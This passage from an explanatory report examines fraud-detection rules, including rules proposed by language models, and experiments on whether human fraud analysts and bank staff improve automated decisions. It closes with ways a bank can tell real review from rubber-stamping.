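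Language models can now suggest candidate rules. *SR-Fraud* (Tan, Ma and Zhang, 2026) tests such a system on payments at the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase. One language model rates each payment's risk from 1 to 5 by comparing it with the customer's recent history, and the system blocks anything rated 4 or 5. Once a week, another model studies the frauds that got through and proposes conditions that might have caught them. An ordinary program turns these into rules, tests them on past outcomes and admits at most five. The rules can only block a payment rated 3 or release one rated 4. The system saves the language model's reasons for audit but doesn't use them to make decisions.

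On 16,140 payments, 813 of them fraudulent, adding the tested rules raised the share of fraud caught by 7.3 percentage points and precision by 5.4 points, with almost no change in the number of payments blocked. The full system also caught 8.1 points more of the fraud than regularly retrained boosted trees, at about the same precision. The testing was important, because the same language model blocked 14.8% of payments instead of 6.1% when it kept its lessons as free text.

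An auditor could read every rule in this system and still not know why a payment got a score of 5, because the rules correct a black box rather than replace it. Human approval of new rules is optional, and the experiment did not use it. Tan and colleagues also acknowledge that they did not formally correct for the number of rules they tried, a weakness that Pande and Zeng set out to fix.

### Too many rules to follow

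Fraud systems typically contain tens to hundreds of rules, according to Martins and colleagues. A single rule is easy to read, but its contribution depends on the other rules. Suppose rules A and B each flag 400 payments, 200 of them fraudulent. If they share 300 payments, including 180 of the frauds, adding B to A brings 100 new alerts and only 20 new frauds. B's precision is 50% by itself but 20% on the alerts it adds. Priorities and blacklists make a rule's contribution harder to judge, because switching off one rule can change what others do.

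Aparício and colleagues built ARMS to find rules that a system could do without. It replays past transactions with different rules switched off and tracks the effect on priorities and blacklists. There are too many combinations to try them all, so one version starts with random combinations, keeps the best, mixes and alters them, and repeats this many times. In tests on data from two online merchants, it removed about half of the first merchant's 193 rules while keeping at least 95% of the fraud detection, and about 80% of the second merchant's rules without raising the false positive rate. Trying random combinations and keeping the best worked about as well at the second merchant, which suggests that many of its rules were redundant.

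The study was limited to what the merchants knew. The first merchant's system had automatically declined about 14 times as many transactions as there were confirmed frauds, and nobody knew how many of the declined customers were honest. A large system is also still hard to follow after pruning. The original 193 rules form 18,528 pairs that might interact, and half as many rules still form more than 4,500 pairs. People audit a system of that size much as they would a black box, by running cases through it and observing the results.

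### Rules that criminals outlast or learn

Rules also become less accurate over time. *ARMS* gives an example of an alert rule that is mostly correct at first but ends up flagging only legitimate transactions. *Reinforcement Learning of Large Language Models for Interpretable Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2026) goes too far in calling fixed rules inadequate against fraudsters who keep adapting. Once someone notices a new scam, an analyst can write a rule against it the same day, while a model needs confirmed examples to learn from.

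A sudden attack in the Coinbase data shows that learned rules can be slow to respond to new fraud. Most of the 235 frauds in one week belonged to a single burst of small payments. The system received the outcome of each payment two weeks late, so no learned rule could have come from that attack. Compared with boosted trees trained before the test began, regular retraining raised the share of the burst caught by 9 percentage points, and the language model alone raised it by 38. The rules added another 3. The language model, the opaque part of the system, reacted fastest because it flagged unusual behaviour in general and did not need earlier examples of this kind of fraud.

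Criminals can also discover a fixed threshold and stay below it. A limit that is the same for everyone is the easiest to learn, because a blocked payment on one account reveals the limit for all of them. A limit based on each customer's habits reveals less. Banks can also change their limits, keep them secret and use a model to catch what the rules miss. Secrecy need not prevent an audit, because the bank's staff and supervisor can follow a model whose details outsiders never see. *Models That Are Interpretable But Not Transparent* (2025) draws this distinction in its title. A customer whose payment the bank holds is an outsider, though, and may get only a partial explanation.

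### Rules that are clear but unfair

Earnest's rule against applicants without a green card was easy to understand, but Massachusetts still alleged that it risked discrimination. In other cases, the wording of a rule may not reveal that risk. Under the rule on new devices and payees, a customer whose usual payment is €20 reaches the limit at €100, while one who usually pays €400 can send up to €2,000. If both have new phones and are paying an electrician for the first time, the bank holds the poorer customer's €150 payment and lets the richer customer's €1,900 through. The rule does not mention income, but it is more likely to hold up ordinary bills for customers whose usual payments are small.

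Rules learned from data can also be unfair to particular groups. If a bank's analysts have investigated one group more closely than others, the bank's records will contain more confirmed fraud in that group, and a program that learns from those records will find conditions that single the group out. The bank has to compare false positives between groups, as it would for a black-box model. US supervisors now exclude simple rule systems from their guidance on models, so a US bank may have to decide for itself to make this comparison.

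A rule is easier to repair once the bank finds a problem with it. The bank could add a condition that the payment must also exceed €500, then replay last year's payments to count how many honest customers in each group the new rule would have spared a delay and how many frauds it would have missed. It might find that the missed frauds were mostly small thefts from people with little money, for whom losing €400 is worse than waiting an hour for a payment. Someone would still have to decide whether sparing honest customers the delay justifies missing those frauds.

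## What human reviewers add: experiments with fraud analysts and bank staff

A readable rule or a good explanation can show an employee why the system flagged a customer, but the employee may still decide no better than the system. Lawmakers and regulators who call for human review expect a reviewer to catch the system's errors, weigh facts it lacks, hear the customer, and answer for the outcome. Researchers have tested whether real fraud analysts and lending staff catch errors and add useful facts, with mixed results. Hardly anyone has measured whether review gives customers a fair hearing or makes anyone answerable for the outcome.

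### Fraud analysts with and without a score

Jesus, Bento and colleagues (2021), in *How can I choose an explainer?*, gave three professional fraud analysts 1,300 real payments to an online retailer. The retailer's model had given all of these payments inconclusive scores, but the researchers already knew which were fraudulent. For 200 payments, the analysts saw only details such as the shipping address and the customer's history. For another 200, they also saw the model's score. For three batches of 300, they saw the score and a post hoc explanation from SHAP, LIME or TreeInterpreter, a method for models built from decision trees. Each explanation listed the six inputs that had moved the score most, in red if they raised the risk and green if they lowered it.

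The analysts judged 62% of the payments correctly without the score and 51% with it. Half the payments were fraudulent, so random guessing would have been right about 50% of the time. With explanations, they got between 57% and 60% right, but the improvement over the score alone could have been due to chance. The score saved them about 15 seconds per payment.

In *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*, Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022) repeated the experiment with the same analysts and retailer, but made it more like the analysts' normal work. Only 15% of the payments were fraudulent, the real rate among payments sent for review, and the analysts could pass doubtful ones to a senior colleague. Each condition had 500 payments. The researchers also added two kinds of fake explanation. One listed inputs picked at random,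 and the other listed irrelevant details, such as the last two digits of an internet address.

| What the analysts saw | Correct, 2021 | Seconds per case, 2021 | Correct, 2022 | Seconds per case, 2022 | Revenue lost, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment details only | 62% | 60 | 77% | 79 | 9.5% |
| Details and score | 51% | 45 | 82% | 51 | 8.9% |
| Score and SHAP | 60% | 46 | 82% | 67 | 9.7% |
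| Score and TreeInterpreter | 57% | 43 | 81% | 66 | 10.0% |
| Score and LIME | 59% | 50 | 83% | 58 | 11.6% |
| Score and random inputs | not tested | not tested | 83% | 56 | 9.0% |
| Score and irrelevant inputs | not tested | not tested | 81% | 62 | 9.7% |

This time the score made the analysts more accurate. The different fraud rates probably explain much of the difference between the two studies' results. Analysts approved most payments in both studies, and approving a payment is correct far more often when 15% of payments are fraudulent than when half are.

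In the second study, an analyst who approved every payment would have been right 85% of the time. Amarasinghe and colleagues therefore measured the revenue lost through wrong decisions, as a share of what perfect decisions would have earned. They counted a missed fraud as a loss of three times the payment's value, and valued an approved honest payment at four times its amount because the customer may come back. If fraudulent and honest payments were the same size on average, approving everything would have lost about 13%. The analysts lost about 9%, so their review added some value, but they missed about half the fraud even with the score.

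The explanations did not significantly improve any measure of the analysts' decisions, and overall they slowed the analysts down. Fake explanations worked about as well as real ones. The analysts could tell the fake ones were poor and felt more confident with the real ones. They were sure of their decision in 36% of cases with LIME, compared with 24% with the score alone. A bank that asks its analysts whether they like the explanations will therefore learn little about whether the explanations help.

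The score saved 28 seconds per payment in the second study, mostly because the analysts asked for a second opinion less often. They asked for one on 5.9% of payments without the score and 2.2% with it. The researchers counted ten minutes for each second opinion, so the drop accounts for about 22 of the 28 seconds.

Three analysts are a very small sample, although they were the retailer's whole team. They also worked through the conditions in much the same order, had little time to get used to each one and received no feedback on their mistakes. Neither study tested an interpretable model or counterfactual explanations. The explanations tested may also have been too repetitive to help analysts tell one payment from another. In the 2021 study, the LIME explanations included the same input for about 90% of payments.

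Evidence from lending is more encouraging than the fraud studies. Lu and Zhang, in *1 + 1 > 2?*, ran a field experiment at a large Asian microloan company. Its loan evaluators predicted repayment better and showed less gender bias when they had both an explanation and a large amount of information about the applicant. Perhaps they had enough information to check the explanation against, and enough time to do so. Explanations can therefore help reviewers, but a bank should test its own explanations before relying on them.

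### Do reviewers correct a biased system?

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether people correct recommendations that discriminate. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*, recruited 1,411 professionals in Germany and Italy, half from banking and half from human resources. Each banker saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose one person in each pair to lend to. The applicants were real people who had earlier received 100 units of experimental money, worth €4.30. The money tripled, and the applicants decided how much to send back. The bankers' pay depended on how much one of their chosen applicants had returned. The recruiters had a similar task, but chose people for their speed at adding numbers.

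Some participants worked alone. Others got advice from either a "generic" AI, which used sex and nationality and favoured men and Germans, or a "fair" AI, which used neither. The researchers told participants which AI they had and warned those with the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

Participants followed the generic AI as often as the fair one and rated the two as equally fair. Even when the AI strongly favored one applicant, they chose that person only about 55% of the time. Some of the generic AI's bias still affected their choices, and participants who used it picked Italians less often than those who worked alone.

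The results for sex are less clear. Participants who worked alone tended to favour women, and this preference disappeared with the fair AI. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, the team's conference paper, reports that the preference became a bias against women with the generic AI, but one passage in the full report describes only a weaker bias against men. The fair AI did not remove German participants' bias against Italians. A bank cannot assume that a fair model will lead to fair decisions if its employees can overrule it.

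The advice did not improve the bankers' returns either. They got back 109 units on average when working alone, no better than choosing at random, and between 107 and 110 with an AI. They would have got back 120 by always following the generic AI and 115 by always following the fair one. The researchers had trained both AIs on these same applicants, so the AIs' advantage over the bankers is probably exaggerated.

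An online game with small stakes is only a rough guide to how a loan officer decides with a full application and a manager to answer to. But in interviews, 13 of the participants described a problem that could arise in any bank. They saw their role as representing their employer and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines, even when these conflicted with their own idea of fairness. They also wanted clearer guidance on when to override the AI, and feedback on whether their decisions had turned out well.

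### Facts the model lacks

Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, studied a company that lends to small businesses, where loan officers make the final decision after an AI recommendation. The officers added more profit beyond the AI's recommendations when they collected and used more "soft" information, which is hard to put into a standard form, such as whether a shop has any customers when an officer visits. They added less when their own interests conflicted with the company's, as might happen if an officer earned a bonus for every loan.

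Without extra information, people may do worse than the model. In a randomised experiment on car loans, Jansen, Nguyen and Shams (2025), in *Rise of the Machines*, found that algorithmic underwriting produced 10.2% higher profits and 6.8% lower default rates than human underwriting. People and the algorithm performed about equally well on simple, low-risk loans, so the algorithm's advantage came from the riskier and more complicated ones, which many banks would send to a person. The two studies are compatible if reviewers add value by finding new facts rather than rereading the data the model has already used.

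However, people do not always make good advice worse. *My Advisor, Her AI, and Me*, a field experiment with a large European savings bank, examined investment advice that bankers produced together with an AI. The results contradicted the concern that bankers would override the AI inefficiently.

In fraud cases, the missing fact often comes from the customer, who can say whether she made the payment. At the retailer, the senior analyst who received a doubtful payment might phone the customer to ask. Amarasinghe and colleagues did not test this step, the most promising part of the review, but assumed that the senior analyst always reached the right answer. None of the other experiments tested an appeal by the customer either. The best evidence for such appeals comes from individual cases. For example, bunq unblocked De Winter's accounts after reading the documents he sent.

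### Automation bias and Ben Green's objection

Automation bias, or relying too much on a computer's output, is a common reason to doubt human review. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI's suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if doing so took extra effort or if they had a favourable view of AI. Dell'Acqua argues in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* that the better an AI is, the less reason its users have to stay attentive, so someone using an excellent system could do worse than someone using a mediocre one.

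In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2021) examined 41 policies on human oversight and concluded that most evidence contradicts their central assumption that people can reliably spot an algorithm's mistakes. People reject good advice as well as accepting bad advice, and explanations can make them trust an algorithm even when it is wrong. Training reduces automation bias but does not remove it. Governments also often ask staff to check an algorithm's predictions after adopting it because it predicts better than those staff do.

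Green's second objection is that oversight rules can make a flawed system look safe. If officials trust an algorithm only when somebody can overrule it, he argues, they should improve it or stop using it. The rules also shift blame from the people who chose the system to the people who operate it. After Detroit police wrongly arrested a man because of a false facial recognition match, the police chief blamed sloppy investigators. Yet senior officials had chosen to use the system, which by the chief's own account was wrong 96% of the time. A bank could similarly blame an analyst for approving hundreds of wrongful freezes, even though managers had chosen the model, the threshold and her daily quota of cases.

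This weakens the claim that review makes someone answerable. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a stricter test, which requires that a system's behaviour can be traced to a person who understood it and could influence it. An analyst who sees only a score and two buttons would fail that test, though the manager who set the threshold might pass.

One reply to Green is that much of the evidence for automation bias comes from people with no stake in the task. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found that many of the studies reporting the bias had online workers do tasks such as guessing whether a defendant would reoffend. Studies that gave experts a task from their own job found much weaker bias or none. The fraud analysts and bankers fit this pattern only partly, since they did not simply follow the computer's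 advice but often made poor decisions anyway.

Better instructions may also help. Arizona State University's *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026) reports a field experiment in which loan officers made more accurate and fairer decisions when encouraged to question the AI's recommendations. Green accepts that some methods look promising, such as having people make a preliminary decision before they see the algorithm's.

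Green's evidence also mostly concerns people who judge a prediction from information they already have, so it applies less to a reviewer who phones the customer and learns something new. Green does not propose removing the reviewer, and doing so would not help the customer, as the people caught by Bank of America's filter discovered. He wants agencies to publish evidence that an algorithm is suitable and that the planned oversight works, and to win public approval before they use it. Banks do not answer to voters in this way, but a supervisor could ask them for the same evidence. It seems right that a bank that relies on human review to justify a risky system should have to show that the review works.

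### Language models that triage alerts and draft case notes

Banks have a strong incentive to automate part of the human review. *Toward Auditable Fraud Detection* (2026) cites an estimate by Nasdaq Verafin, which sells software for this work, that teams fighting financial crime spend about 27% of their hours on false positives. Developers now propose using language models to sort alerts, gather evidence and draft case notes.

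There is little public evidence on how well human review works in practice. Gabani (2026), in *Operational Evidence Gaps for LLMs in Fraud Detection and Trust-and-Safety Workflows*, reviewed 18 sources on fraud and investigations and found that only three contained evidence involving human users. None gave clear figures for the time or cost of each decision, or showed whether the model's stated confidence matched how often it was right. Gabani also found little work on appeals. Banks may have better figures that they keep private, partly to avoid helping criminals.

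Torres, Cheng and Hu (2026), in *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs*, required a language model to cite evidence for its reasoning on money-laundering alerts and checked whether its decision changed when the relevant facts did. The system scored 0.98 for valid citations and 0.88 for how well the evidence supported its reasoning, but its F1 score for choosing which cases to escalate was only 0.62. A well-referenced case note can therefore still recommend the wrong action. F1 combines recall and precision, so a score of 0.62 could mean, for example, that the system found 62% of the serious cases and that 62% of its escalations were correct.

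Another system, described in *FAA Framework* (2025), investigates card fraud in about seven steps per case. Between 72% and 83% of the steps supported its final decision. A record of those steps would be useful to an auditor, but the figures do not show whether an analyst would decide better after reading it. Newer models may well write better notes, but that could make the analyst's job harder, because a fluent and usually correct draft gives her little reason to open the underlying file. A bank could show her the evidence first and hide the system's recommendation until she has recorded her own view.

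### 5,795 flags at ten minutes each

In the earlier example of a bank with a million accounts, the model flags 800 fraudsters and 4,995 honest customers. If an analyst spends ten minutes on each of the 5,795 flags, the reviews take about 966 hours. Amarasinghe and colleagues allowed ten minutes for a senior analyst to look into a payment and perhaps contact the customer. The earlier estimate of about 4,000 hours used longer reviews and included time to document the cases the analysts cleared.

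Spread over a year, 966 hours is roughly 60% of one analyst's working time. At $50 an hour, the reviews cost about $48,300, or just under $10 for each honest customer flagged. But if all the flags arrived in one week, the bank would need 24 analysts. The retailer's analysts averaged 51 seconds per case when they had a score. At that speed, the reviews would take 82 or 83 hours, so a manager might think ten minutes per case is too long.

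The number of hours does not measure how good the decisions are. With the score, the retailer's analysts wrongly rejected 12% of honest payments and caught 49% of fraudulent ones. At those rates, the bank's analysts would save the accounts of about 4,400 honest customers and wrongly close 600. They would also let about 400 of the 800 fraudsters keep their accounts. These figures are only illustrative, because account fraud differs from payment fraud, and analysts with ten minutes and a phone should do better than analysts who spend less than a minute on most payments. Still, a bank that adds human review should expect to miss some fraud that automatic closures would have stopped.

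### How to tell real review from rubber-stamping

The override rate, the share of flags that reviewers overturn, is the easiest sign to check. In the example, perfect reviewers would overturn about 86% of the flags. If the bank's reviewers overturn only 5% of the flags, or 290, at least 4,705 honest customers still lose their accounts. The right rate depends on how often the system is wrong, so a regulator could not sensibly set one figure for every bank.

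A high override rate does not prove that review is good either. Participants in the Joint Research Centre's experiment often ignored the AI without making better choices. Green cites evidence that US judges often overrode recommendations to release defendants, and treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score. A bank should therefore check how often its reviewers are right, both when they agree with the system and when they overrule it, and compare the results across customer groups.

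Blind samples can help show whether the score sways reviewers. The bank gives some reviewers a set of old cases without the score and others the same cases with it. Suppose reviewers without the score clear 80% of the honest customers, and those with it clear only 50%. The score is then leading reviewers to reject people they would otherwise have cleared. The bank can also mix cases that it knows the system wrongly flagged into the normal queue. If reviewers uphold 24 of 200 of these mistaken flags, their error rate is 12%, give or take about 4.5 percentage points. A reviewer who upholds nearly all of them is rubber-stamping the system's decisions, even if she fills in the form carefully.

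Review time is useful mainly for identifying reviews that were too short. Nobody can read a customer's file and phone her in 20 seconds. But longer reviews are not necessarily better, since the retailer's analysts took longer when they were given explanations and their decisions did not improve. The bank should look at what reviewers did with the time, such as whether they opened the transaction history or contacted the customer, and whether they found information that was not in the model's data.

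Reviewers also need the authority to act on what they find, including by choosing a milder measure than closing the account. Some agencies require a written justification and a supervisor's approval for every override. This creates a useful record, but it also encourages reviewers to agree with the system if agreeing takes only one click. The experiment with 2,784 people suggests that even a little extra effort can discourage corrections. A bank could ask analysts for a short reason whether they agree or disagree with the system, and make sure that time spent investigating does not cause them to miss their targets.

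A working appeals process lets the bank check reviewers' decisions against facts that only the customer may know. The bank should record how many customers appeal, how many win and how long they wait to get their money back. If 40% of appeals succeed, the first reviewers are probably missing a lot. A very low number of appeals could mean that customers are satisfied or that they don't know how to appeal. Someone other than the first reviewer should decide the appeal, and the first reviewer should learn the result. The retailer's analysts said they got regular feedback in their normal work, including examples of cases they had got wrong.
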